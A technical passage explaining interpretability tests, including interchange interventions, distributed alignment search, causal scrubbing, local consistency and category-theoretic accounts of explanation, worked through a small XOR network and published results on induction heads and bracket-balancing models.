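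Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under a few minor conditions, the requirement of separate clusters follows from the other requirements. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025), which restates the theory in terms of category theory, gives examples that meet the other requirements without separate clusters. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) adopted constructive abstraction for neural networks.

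### Interchange interventions on the XOR network

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which activations mean "P is true", so a researcher can't just set P's cluster to true. In an interchange intervention, she instead runs the network on one input, the base, but gives the cluster the values it takes on another, the source. In the algorithm, she sets P to the value it has on the same source. She doesn't need to know how the network encodes P, because she knows P's value on the source.

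Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these paired interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

IIA = (number of interchange interventions with matching outputs) / (number of interchange interventions)

The XOR network has 16 inputs, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of base and source. If P is aligned with the cluster {e, f}, then after an interchange e + f is 1 if P is true on the source and 0 otherwise, while g + h is still 1 if Q is true on the base and 0 otherwise. The network's output, ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), is therefore 1 exactly when P is true on the source and Q is true on the base. The algorithm's output follows the same rule, so all 256 pairs match and the IIA is 100%. The IIA is also 100% when Q is aligned with {g, h}, and when the researcher replaces both clusters at once, each from its own source, which gives 4,096 combinations.

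If P is aligned with e alone, f keeps its value from the base. Of the 16 possible sources, four have e = 1, four have f = 1, and eight have neither. The table groups the 256 pairs by these three cases. A pair counts as a match only when the network's output is exactly 1 for true or 0 for false.

| On the source | On the base | Pairs | Network's output | Algorithm's output | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
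| e = 1 | f = 0, Q true | 24 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| e = 1 | f = 1, Q true | 8 | 2 | 1 | no |
| e = 1 | f = 0, Q false | 24 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| e = 1 | f = 1, Q false | 8 | 1 | 0 | no |
| f = 1 | f = 0, Q true | 24 | 0 | 1 | no |
| f = 1 | f = 1, Q true | 8 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| f = 1 | Q false | 32 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| neither | f = 0, Q true | 48 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| neither | f = 1, Q true | 16 | 1 | 0 | no |
| neither | Q false | 64 | 0 | 0 | yes |

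The mismatches add up to 8 + 8 + 24 + 16 = 56, so 200 of the 256 pairs match, and the IIA is 25/32, or about 78%.

One failing pair has the base (+1, +1, +1, −1), where P is false and Q is true, and the source (−1, +1, +1, +1), where P is true because f is 1. The algorithm takes P from the source and returns true. In the network, e is 0 on both inputs, so the interchange leaves the output at 0. Replacing f as well would make the output 1.

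The score of 78% is weak evidence that e represents P, because a neuron with no effect would score 75%. Replacing such a neuron leaves the network's output at its base value, which is wrong only when Q is true on the base and P differs between base and source. This happens in a quarter of the pairs. An IIA therefore means little without a baseline of this kind. The score also depends on how one reads the output. If any positive number counts as true, the eight pairs with an output of 2 become matches and the score for e rises to 81%.

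### Searching for directions instead of neurons

The clusters in the XOR network are easy to find because someone built them. In trained networks, a variable is often spread over many neurons, and one neuron can take part in representing several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes x₁ AND x₂ for inputs of 0 or 1. It has two neurons,

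n₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

n₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

and returns true when n₁ + n₂ − 1.8 is positive. It is right on all four inputs. Suppose a researcher aligns x₁ with n₁ and runs the base (0, 1) with the source (1, 1). The algorithm now has two true inputs and returns true. The network combines n₁ = 0.60 from the source with n₂ = 0.94 from the base, and 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so it returns false.

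Despite this failure, the network does represent x₁ separately, because its two neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20°. If the researcher rotates the activations back, replaces the first coordinate and then restores the rotation, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum, 1.88, exceeds 1.8, so the network returns true, as the algorithm predicts.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns such a rotation. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many rotated coordinates each high-level variable gets. For each base and source, the method computes

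new activations = R⁻¹(coordinates of R·base to keep + coordinates of R·source to insert)

where R is the rotation. It then runs the rest of the network and compares the output with what the algorithm predicts. Gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments that reduce the error, improves R. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed, so the search changes only where the researcher intervenes.

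Later work relaxed some of these choices. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) has the method learn the number of coordinates, which was previously set by hand. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with any learnable invertible function in place of a rotation, and sets aside a leftover subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

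Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on small networks that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation. The answer is true if the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural algorithm computes whether the objects in each pair are equal, then compares the two results. Other algorithms also solve the task, including one that stores the identity of the first object and leaves everything else to the final step. All the networks had perfect accuracy, so accuracy could not distinguish these hypotheses. The table gives the best IIA for each hypothesis at each layer, over the network and subspace sizes tried. Chance is about 0.50.

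| Hypothesis and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations, DAS | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Left equality relation only, DAS | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object, DAS | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Both equality relations, search over groups of neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Without a rotation, a researcher would have rejected a hypothesis that fits the first layer perfectly. The failure of the first-object hypothesis is equally important because it shows that DAS could not fit every algorithm that solves the task. However, the scores may be somewhat inflated, because Geiger and colleagues measured them on the same data they used to fit the rotations and reported the best of three runs for each.

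Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the task. In small networks, the method could not raise the IIA. When they made the hidden layer orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, the IIA rose, because DAS could search through the many accidental mechanisms in a wide random layer. A high IIA in a very wide network is therefore weaker evidence than the same IIA in a narrow one.

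Researchers can misidentify what a variable represents even when the score is perfect. In a second experiment, the target was BERT, a language model, after training to decide whether one sentence entails another that differs from it by one word. For example, "talking to someone in a taxi" entails "talking to someone in a car". Negation reverses the relation between the words, so the hypothesised algorithm had one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for negation. Using DAS, Geiger and colleagues found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00 in the ninth layer. But they could then split the subspace for entailment almost perfectly into a part for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 0.98, so the subspace stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

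A small change to the XOR network shows how this can happen. Suppose the first layer copied a and b, and a later layer computed whether they differed. Replacing both copies with those from a source would make the later layer compute the source's value of P. Aligning P with the two copies would give an IIA of 100% at a layer where the network had not yet computed P. The equality networks passed a further test for this problem, since attempts to find the first object's identity inside the subspace for left equality scored only 0.50 or 0.51.

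### A more general theory

In DAS, the researcher intervenes on a direction that runs across several neurons, which the original definitions did not allow. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to cover such interventions and argue that it can serve as a foundation for all of mechanistic interpretability.

The XOR network shows why the theory needed extending. Rotating the pair (e, f) by 45° gives the coordinates (e + f)/√2 and (e − f)/√2. An interchange on the first coordinate alone gives an IIA of 100%, because later neurons depend on e and f only through their sum. But this intervention does not always set e to the same constant, because the new value of e depends partly on e − f, which comes from the base. If e = f = 0 on the base and e = 1, f = 0 on the source, both neurons end up at 0.5, a value that neither takes on any of the sixteen inputs.

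Geiger and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention. A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant, a soft intervention replaces it with another function, and an "interventional" transforms the existing mechanism into a new one. In their example, X is a digit and Y is true when X is greater than 5. Making Y always true is a hard intervention, and making Y true when X is at most 5 is a soft one. An interventional might be "negate whatever Y's mechanism returns", which can be applied to any mechanism.

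Since interventionals include every possible transformation of a model, the theory has to pick out those that act on a well-defined part of it. Hard interventions obey two rules. Interventions on different variables can be done in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable overrides the first. Negation breaks the second rule, because negating twice restores the original value. Interventions on a rotated coordinate obey both rules. Geiger and colleagues call a set of interventions with this structure an intervention algebra, and prove that its members can be treated as hard interventions on a new set of variables. They define modular features as variables that have this structure and can be reached by a bijective translation, which is a reversible change of description.

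This framework makes two common ideas precise. A neuron is polysemantic if it helps represent more than one concept, as n₁ does in the 20° network. In the simplest case, a rotation produces coordinates that each represent only one concept. The linear representation hypothesis, which holds that linear representations are enough for analysing networks, becomes the claim that rotations are the only translations researchers need. Geiger and colleagues don't want to build this hypothesis into the theory, and they cite "onion" representations in simple recurrent networks, which researchers could not access linearly. The formal work mostly defines modular features, and whether a given neuron is polysemantic or a given network linear is then an empirical question about which translation works.

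The extended theory also allows for degrees of faithfulness. The original equation either holds or fails, and in a large trained network it almost always fails somewhere. Geiger and colleagues replace it with a score,

S over interventions u of Sim( τ(L(x; u)), A(τ(x); ω(u)) )

where Sim measures how similar the two results are, and S summarises the similarities over a chosen probability distribution of interventions. IIA is the special case in which Sim is 1 for matching outputs and 0 otherwise, and S is the average. Someone with a safety-critical application might use the worst case instead. By that measure, aligning P with e scores 0 rather than 78%, because at least one pair fails. Choosing the measure and the distribution is left to the user, so some of the pragmatist's freedom returns at this point.

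Finally, the theory specifies which details a proxy may omit. Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment of this kind combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. In the XOR network, e and f merge into a single variable with the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The first two values then merge into "true", and the third becomes "false". The proxy may omit which of a and b was true because the two merged values have the same effect on everything later in the network. Total cholesterol fails because it merges states with different effects.

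### Do other methods reduce to causal abstraction?

Geiger and colleagues claim that the theory unifies many interpretability methods, including LIME, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and activation steering. The cases of LIME and sparse autoencoders suggest that the claim is partly right.

LIME can be treated as causal abstraction if giving the model an input counts as an intervention on its input variable. The target and the proxy then each have two variables, with the input causing the output, and both translations are the identity. For the spam filter, the interventions are the four copies of the message, with the same probabilities as in the query framework, and the score is again the average squared difference between the outputs. The two-word proxy scores 0.20/2.25, or about 0.09, which is LIME's misfit divided by the total weight of the copies. This treatment therefore accounts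 for the misfit but leaves out the complexity penalty, which makes LIME's proxies readable.

However, a chain with only an input and an output has no internal variable to intervene on, so the score measures only behavioural faithfulness, as with the lookup table for the XOR network. Geiger and colleagues accept this, writing that without further grounding in causal abstraction, methods like LIME reveal nothing meaningful about the causal structure between input and output. Calling LIME a case of causal abstraction helps show what LIME leaves untested, but it doesn't make LIME's proxies mechanistic explanations.

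Sparse autoencoders fit this view less well. An encoder turns a layer's activations into a longer list of features, and a decoder turns the features back into activations. Geiger and colleagues treat an autoencoder that reconstructs activations perfectly as a bijective translation, but they point out that real autoencoders never reconstruct perfectly and so are approximate translations at best.

Perfect reconstruction would not be enough for a bijective translation, which also needs every combination of feature values to correspond to a state of the network. For example, a layer with one activation, x, can be reconstructed perfectly by an autoencoder with two features, r = ReLU(x) and s = ReLU(−x), and the decoder r − s. When x = −3, the features are r = 0 and s = 3. If a researcher then sets r to 2, the decoder gives 2 − 3 = −1, and encoding −1 gives r = 0 and s = 1, so the intervention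 on r has not held. The encoder only produces pairs in which at least one feature is zero, so no activation corresponds to the pair (2, 3). An autoencoder with many more features than neurons will generally also have combinations that correspond to no activation, so researchers can't assume that its features are separate variables in the theory's sense.

Activation steering, in which researchers add a vector to a network's activations to change its behaviour, shows another limit to the unification. Geiger and colleagues can represent it by choosing an ω that translates steering interventions. But they warn that an analysis without interchange interventions will not uncover how the network reasons, even if it shows how to control the network. Steering can push activations to values no input produces, along directions the network never uses.

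### What a perfect score leaves open

The meaning of a perfect score also depends on which interventions count. In the XOR network, no input makes e and f both 1. Setting both to 1 while Q is false gives an output of ReLU(1 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 1, or true. The algorithm returns false whenever Q is false, so no setting of P reproduces this result. Beckers and Halpern require every low-level state to have a translation, and by that standard the two-step algorithm is not an abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues let τ leave such states untranslated, so the algorithm still counts as one. Leaving them out is reasonable when explaining how the network handles its actual inputs, but the omission matters to anyone who plans to edit activations directly.

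IIA also compares only the outputs, whereas the original equation compares every variable. With several intermediate variables, an IIA of 100% does not imply that the algorithm perfectly abstracts the network, although Geiger and colleagues draw this inference in their 2023 paper. Suppose someone adds a neuron k = ReLU(g + h) to the XOR network, in the layer after g and h, adds a variable R = P OR Q to the algorithm, and aligns R with k. If nothing else uses k or R, replacing them never changes either model's output, so the IIA stays at 100% for every combination of interventions. But k is 0 both when P alone is true and when P and Q are both false, while R is true in the first case and false in the second. No translation of k can therefore give R, and a test that compared intermediate values would reject the claim of perfect abstraction. Related tests, such as causal scrubbing and checks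 of local consistency, differ from IIA in which interventions they use or where they compare the models.

In the network that merely copies a and b, the alignment map computes XOR when it translates the copies into P. If researchers allow arbitrarily complicated alignment maps, they can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network, so a high IIA is informative only if they restrict the map, for instance to rotations.

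Another limit is that researchers must propose the high-level algorithm before they search the network for it, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls "what-then-where". DAS automates only the search. Cognitive science offered an obvious candidate algorithm for the equality task, but most of what a language model does has no such candidate. A researcher who had tested the small modular-addition network for carrying would probably have got a low score, and could not have learned from it that the network used Fourier transforms. A low score also doesn't prove the hypothesis wrong, because the researcher may have looked at the wrong layer, allowed too few coordinates, or used rotations where the network's representation is not linear.

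## Stricter and looser tests of whether a hypothesised computation matches a network

An algorithm can have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% and still misdescribe parts of the network that don't affect its output, because the measure compares only outputs. Causal scrubbing also compares only outputs, but it changes much more of the network at once. Causal abstraction, as Geiger and colleagues define it, compares every variable after every intervention, but it requires an explicit alignment map. Local consistency also compares every variable, but only one step of the computation at a time.

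### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) treats any hypothesis about a network as implying that certain changes to the network are harmless. If neurons e and f in the XOR network matter only for whether P is true, then giving them the values they take on any other input with the same P should not affect the output. Causal scrubbing makes all the changes that should be harmless under the hypothesis and checks whether the network still behaves as before. It intervenes only on the network and uses the algorithm only to determine which changes are allowed.

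The researcher draws the algorithm as a graph and matches each of its variables to a node in the network. The test then has four steps:

1. Unfold the network's graph into a tree, with a separate copy of each node for every path from that node to the output, so that each copy can receive a different input.
2. Draw a reference input at random from the data set.
3. Work backwards from the output. For a node that the hypothesis matches to a variable, draw a new input at random from those that give the variable the same value, and repeat the procedure for that node's own parents with the new input as the reference. For a node that the hypothesis calls irrelevant, use its value on any random input.
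4. Run the network with these values, and compare its average output over many reference inputs with the intact network's average. The "output" here is usually the loss, a number that measures how far a prediction is from the correct answer.

In the XOR network, let e and f together form the node for P, and g and h the node for Q. On the reference input (+1, −1, −1, +1), P and Q are both true. The test might draw the input (−1, +1, +1, +1) for P and (+1, +1, +1, −1) for Q. This sets (e, f, g, h) to (0, 1, 1, 0) instead of (1, 0, 0, 1), and the output is still ReLU(0 + 1 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 1. Every other permitted draw also leaves the output unchanged, so the hypothesis passes.

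Now suppose the hypothesis matches P to e alone and treats f as irrelevant. The test then gives f its value on a random input, and the network returns the wrong truth value in 3/16 of runs. A loss that counts wrong answers would reveal these errors. But if the researcher averages the network's raw output, the average rises only from 0.25 to 0.28, because most of the false positives and false negatives offset each other.

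Unfolding the graph into a tree allows more mixing of inputs than interchange interventions on the original graph. Suppose an input A feeds B and C, B also feeds C, and B and C feed the output D. In the original graph, the values of B and C determine D, so replacing them can make D depend on at most two different inputs. In the tree, one copy of B feeds D and another feeds C, so the three paths A–B–D, A–B–C–D and A–C–D can carry three different inputs.

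Many researchers test whether a component matters by setting its value to zero or to its average. Redwood Research prefers to use the value the component takes on another input, chosen at random. The component may never take the value zero or its average in normal operation, so setting it to either can make the network fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. A value from a random input stays within the component's usual range and removes only its connection to the current input.

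### Results on induction heads and brackets

The usual score is the share of loss recovered:

(baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − intact loss)

The baseline is the loss when the behaviour is unrelated to the input. A perfect hypothesis scores 100%, but scores can be negative or above 100%.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022) applied the test to a small language model with two layers of attention heads, which are components that copy information from one position in a text to another. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "Dursley", which the model receives as "D", "urs" and "ley", and later contains "Durs", the head predicts "ley". In the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each piece of text with the piece before it. The induction head then finds the position marked "urs" and copies "ley" from it.

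An attention head matches a query from the current position against a key from each available position, and copies values from the positions it attends to. In the standard account of induction heads, the queries and values depend only on the text at their own positions, and the keys depend only on the text one position earlier. The model's loss was 0.160 when intact and 0.213 when the induction heads ran on unrelated text. The table gives the share of this difference that each hypothesis recovered.

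| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average attention of all first-layer heads to nearby text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Extends queries and keys to the last three pieces of text | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treats three of those heads as always attending to the current piece | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
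| Also separates typical from atypical positions for the fourth head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

Each part of the standard account looked better when tested alone than the whole account did, which is a good reason to test all the claims together. A higher score also need not mean a better explanation. The hypothesis in the table that scored 91% did so partly by exempting four heads from the test. The next two describe more of what those heads do but score slightly lower.

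Redwood Research also tested a hypothesis about a small network that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. The hypothesis was roughly that two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing brackets, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. It recovered 93% of the loss. Adding claims about how the heads compute these properties reduced the figure to 72%.

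Even the 72% score makes the detailed hypothesis look better than it is. The scrubbed network had a loss of 1.22, which is worse than the 0.573 a model would get by ignoring its input and always giving "balanced" a probability of 26%, its true frequency. The percentage looks respectable because it is measured against a baseline with a loss of 4.30, that of a confident network with shuffled labels. The comparison with a constant prediction is somewhat unfair, since the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily and the scrubbed network still carries information about its input. A member of the Redwood Research team later wrote that his biggest regret about the work was thinking he knew how to interpret such numbers. He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct, but he didn't know whether one that scored 50% was mostly right or nearly useless.

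Networks with a known mechanism give clearer evidence. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* (2023) used a target that adds four digits in the order ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃, and tested 24 hypotheses, one for each order of the digits. All 24 give the same final sum, so outputs alone could not distinguish them. Swapping x₀ and x₁ correctly left the loss unchanged, because the intermediate sums stay the same. Other changes raised the loss, generally by more when more intermediate sums were wrong. But causal scrubbing can only check the steps that a hypothesis specifies. A hypothesis that specifies only that part of the network sorts a list will pass whichever sorting algorithm the network uses.

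### Local consistency

The second test, locally consistent abstraction, keeps the alignment map explicit. For each variable v in the algorithm, write x for the values that feed the matching node in the network, Lᵥ for the network's computation at that node, and Aᵥ for the algorithm's. The condition is

τᵥ(Lᵥ(x)) = Aᵥ(τ(x))

This is the commuting diagram from the XOR example, checked separately at each node. Computing one step and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then computing the step.

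Researchers usually don't know the translation τ in advance, so they train it, and they accept the algorithm if some τ satisfies the condition. They have to fix how τ translates the final output beforehand, because otherwise a useless algorithm could pass with a τ that translates every output to the same value.

If the algorithm agreed exactly with the network at each step, for every possible state, it would also be a causal abstraction of the network, because agreement at each step guarantees agreement over any number of steps. In practice, researchers check a sample of states and tolerate small errors, so an algorithm can pass one test and fail the other.

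### Explanations on which the tests disagree

Any explanation that satisfies full causal abstraction also passes local consistency and the output-only interchange test. There are probably no other implications among the four tests, although nobody has written out a counterexample for every pair. The table shows five cases in which the tests differ.

| Explanation | Full causal abstraction | Interchange interventions, outputs only | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency |
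|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes an invented circuit that does not affect the output | rejects | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Mentions only one of two identical mechanisms | rejects | rejects | rejects | often accepts |
| Only copies its input from node to node | rejects | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Makes errors that cancel on average | rejects | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Simulates a chaotic system with 32-bit instead of 64-bit numbers | large error | large error | large error | small error |

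The tests can disagree when a network duplicates a mechanism. Suppose a network computes P in two places, p₁ and p₂, and outputs their average. The explanation mentions only p₁ and claims that the output equals P. On any ordinary input p₁ = p₂, so the output is P and the explanation passes local consistency. Now take a base input with P = 0 and a source with P = 1. An interchange intervention on p₁ makes the network output (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, but the algorithm outputs 1, so the explanation fails. It also fails causal scrubbing, because scrubbing gives the unmentioned p₂ a value from a random input. It would fail local consistency too if the researcher drew p₁ and p₂ from separate inputs, so the result of that test depends on how she samples the states.

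*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives a simple example of cancelling errors. The task is to compute the XOR of two bits, but the target is a bad model that always returns the first bit. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second. Causal scrubbing is therefore allowed to swap any two inputs that share a second bit, which leaves the first bit random.

| Input | Correct answer | Target's output | Target's loss | Average loss after swaps |
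|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The swaps change the expected loss on every input but leave the average at 0.5, so the false hypothesis recovers all of the loss. The other three tests compare results input by input and reject the hypothesis, because the first and second bits differ on half of the inputs. The changes are more likely to cancel out when the target performs badly, because the swaps then have more mistakes to correct.

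Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing accept an invented circuit because they compare only outputs, which the circuit does not affect. If every variable in a hypothesis stores the whole input, no other input gives it the same value, so causal scrubbing has nothing to swap in and leaves the network unchanged. In a chaotic system, small differences grow quickly. If rounding to 32 bits introduces an error of 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) and each step doubles it, the error reaches 1 after 24 steps. Local consistency compares one step at a time and adds up the errors, so the total stays tiny.

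A false hypothesis can even make a network look better than it is. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* (2022) describes a guessing game with an easy mode and a hard mode that occur equally often. In easy mode, a correct answer scores 2 and a wrong one −1. In hard mode, a correct answer scores 10 and a wrong one −20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0 in both modes. The model can't compute the answer, so it guesses in easy mode and outputs "I don't know" in hard mode, for an average score of 0.25. Under the false hypothesis, the model gives the correct answer in hard mode. Causal scrubbing may then replace a hard input with an easy one on which the model's guess happens to match the hard input's correct answer. This happens half the time and raises the average score to about 2.6.

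### Why compare averages, and what a worst case adds

Comparing results input by input would prevent this kind of cancellation. *Causal scrubbing* rejects this approach because explanations would then have to account for noise. For example, a hypothesis about a network with random weights would have to reproduce its output on every input, even though the network does nothing interesting. The average is the right quantity to compare when the goal is to explain why a model has a low average loss.

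Requiring outputs to match wouldn't rule out every cancellation either. *Causal scrubbing* points out that a network might compute sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x) with three components. A hypothesis that mentions only one sin(x) would match every output but miss two of the components.

Redwood researchers who replied to *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* suggested looking for the worst case by letting an adversary choose which permitted swaps to make. If a hypothesis is true, making only some of the swaps it permits should be as harmless as making all of them. In the two-bit example, the adversary could swap 00 with 10 but leave 01 and 11 alone. The average loss becomes (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75, which shows that the hypothesis is false.

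One of the replies also expressed regret at having presented causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses. More accurately, the method derives a strong prediction from a hypothesis. A failed prediction counts against the hypothesis, but a successful one doesn't prove it. *Causal scrubbing* suggests that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation. An unsolved problem with the adversarial version is that the adversary may want to describe the network with a graph that can't be combined with the original one.

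### Computational cost

Causal scrubbing visits a node once for every path from it to the output, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. A graph that splits into two branches and rejoins 20 times in a row has 2²⁰ paths, or about a million. One could follow a random sample of the paths, but it isn't known whether this would keep the extra strictness that comes from following every path.

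A single interchange intervention takes time proportional to the size of the two models, as does a single check of local consistency. But the number of possible combinations of interventions is exponential, so researchers test only a sample. For local consistency, most of the computation goes into learning the alignment map, which in the worst case is as hard as breaking a code. For example, a node in the network might hold an encrypted copy of the input while the matching variable holds the input itself. Both models may take little compute to run, but translating between them requires undoing the encryption.

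### What it means to explain behaviour on a distribution of inputs

The tests give different results partly because they detect different faults. Causal scrubbing and output-only interchange interventions penalise an explanation for omitting a mechanism that affects the output, but not for inventing one that doesn't. Local consistency penalises invented mechanisms but can miss omissions. Full causal abstraction penalises both. But if the aim is to explain a network only on its actual inputs, leaving out a second copy of a mechanism isn't clearly a fault. The copies give the same result on those inputs, and the omission shows only when an intervention puts the network into a state that no input would produce.

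Similarly, a node might have the same value on every input in the data set and a different value on other inputs. Local consistency accepts some explanations that treat the node as a constant. The other tests sometimes reject these explanations, because their interventions can change the node's value.

The difficulty remains under full causal abstraction. For example, a network has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and copies X₁ to an intermediate variable X₃ and then to the output. X₂ has no effect on the output. The only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so X₁ and X₂ are always equal. The proxy is a chain, Y₁ → Y₂ → Y₃, in which each variable copies the one before it. A researcher aligns Y₂ with X₃ and Y₃ with the output, but aligns Y₁ with the wrong input, X₂.

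Every variable translates correctly on both inputs. Interventions on the intermediate variable also agree, since setting X₃ to 1 on the input (0, 0) makes the output 1, and setting Y₂ to 1 makes Y₃ equal to 1. The proxy therefore counts as a valid causal abstraction, even though it implies that X₂ causes the output. It would predict 0 on the input (1, 0), where the network returns 1.

One response is that the proxy is valid because the definition requires agreement only on (0, 0) and (1, 1). No test on a limited set of inputs can guarantee how a network behaves on others, since one can always construct a second network that matches the first on the tested inputs and differs on another. This is correct but doesn't fully answer the puzzle, because the complaint is that the proxy attributes the output to the wrong cause even on the two permitted inputs, and the failure on (1, 0) reveals that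 error.

A researcher can also attach a condition to the explanation, such as "valid when X₁ = X₂". Networks often learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and fail on contrived ones, and a researcher may reasonably want to explain only the typical cases. The proxy's predictions are correct under the condition, and users can see where the predictions may fail, but the proxy still attributes the output to X₂.

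Whether causal scrubbing can detect the mistake depends on how the researcher draws the graph. If the graph had separate arrows from X₁ and X₂ to X₃, causal scrubbing would replace the supposedly irrelevant X₁ with its value from a random input, which could expose the mistake. But this would run the network on unequal inputs, which the distribution excludes. If the graph treated the pair (X₁, X₂) as a single node, every permitted swap would keep the two inputs equal, and the hypothesis would pass.

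The strictest test, which combines all the others and accepts only explanations that pass every one, is not obviously the best. Explanations that pass it are harder to find and may have to be longer, and no one knows how much the added strictness helps them hold up on unfamiliar inputs. The strictness is easiest to justify for someone who plans to edit activations and so needs to know what interventions do. Someone who uses an explanation to detect anomalies, however, wants it to fail when the network starts working in an unusual way, so the test should not force the explanation to include the unusual mechanism.

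Another interpretability researcher, commenting on Redwood Research's post, worried that causal scrubbing might be too strict a test for a circuit. The Redwood team member who doubted the percentages proposed using the score while searching for explanations, then judging the explanations by what people could do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the network or recognising when it switches mechanisms.

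## The view that an explanation maps a model's parts to described parts, as briefly as possible

Causal scrubbing and related tests require a starting hypothesis and don't provide a way to choose among the hypotheses that pass. Some researchers have tried to solve both problems with category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine. They define an explanation as a set of descriptions, one for each part of a model, that fit together in the same way as the parts. They consider the best explanation to be the shortest one that is accurate enough.

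### Categories, functors and string diagrams

A category consists of objects and arrows between them, called morphisms. If one arrow ends where another begins, the category also contains their composite, the arrow that does the first and then the second. Every object has an arrow that changes nothing, and the composite of a series of arrows does not depend on how they are grouped.

In the XOR network, the objects are kinds of state: the inputs (a, b, c, d), the activations (e, f, g, h) and the output (i). Layer 0 is an arrow from the inputs to the activations, and layer 1 is an arrow from the activations to the output. Composing the two arrows gives the whole network.

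The categories used in this work also let arrows run side by side. If ∘ means "after" and ⊗ means "alongside", the two-step algorithm is

AND ∘ (XOR ⊗ XOR)

A string diagram is a drawing of such a formula, with a box for each process and a wire for each variable. Wires a and b enter one XOR box, and c and d enter another. Their output wires, p and q, enter an AND box. Only the connections matter, so sliding the boxes around doesn't change the process.

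A functor translates one category into another. It sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and the translation of a composite is always the composite of the translations:

F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f)

The diagram doesn't compute anything until a functor assigns a function to each box. One functor could send the XOR box to the ordinary operation on true and false. Another could send it to a pair of neurons, ReLU(x − y − 1) + ReLU(y − x − 1), and send the AND box to ReLU(p + q − 1). With the second functor, the diagram computes exactly what the XOR network computes.

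### From sentences to diagrams

Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023), in *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, offered what they call the first formal definition of "explanation" in their field. They define an explanation in a given language as either a set of sentences (a syntactic explanation) or a model of those sentences in the logician's sense (a semantic explanation). In their example, the sentence "if it flies and is not an animal, it is a plane" is a syntactic explanation, and its truth function is a semantic one.

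The distinction fits the two proxies for the XOR network because the formula (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) and the list of four inputs are different sentences with the same truth function. However, the definition doesn't require the sentences to be true of the model. An explainer is any process that outputs a prediction together with an explanation, so a process that attached the sentence about planes to every prediction would qualify.

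Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, tie descriptions to a model's structure. They treat a model as a string diagram together with a functor that gives each wire and box a concrete counterpart. An interpretation then assigns human terms at both the abstract level, where a variable might mean "brightness", and the concrete level, where its value 0 might mean "dark" and its value 1 "bright". Researchers can draw a string diagram of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, but that is not enough to interpret the model because most of the diagram's internal boxes have no known meaning.

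If the parts have meanings, the diagram supports several kinds of argument. In the two-step algorithm, no wire leads from c to p, so c cannot influence p. Replacing the box that computes p with a constant is an intervention. XOR gives the same result when its inputs are swapped, so one can redraw the diagram to prove that swapping a and b never changes the output. Tull and colleagues mainly want to encourage the use of models with meaningful structure from the start, such as causal models. They leave open how to learn such structure from data.

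### The explanation inside a trained network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to expect meaningful structure in networks that nobody designed to have it. Their "explanatory view" is that a network that does well on new data has picked up regularities in its training data, and its internal computations contain an implicit explanation of its outputs. They contrast this with treating the network as an oracle, whose predictions people can trust only because of its track record.

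A network's ur-explanation is the idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation, which in practice means matching the network's values at every layer.

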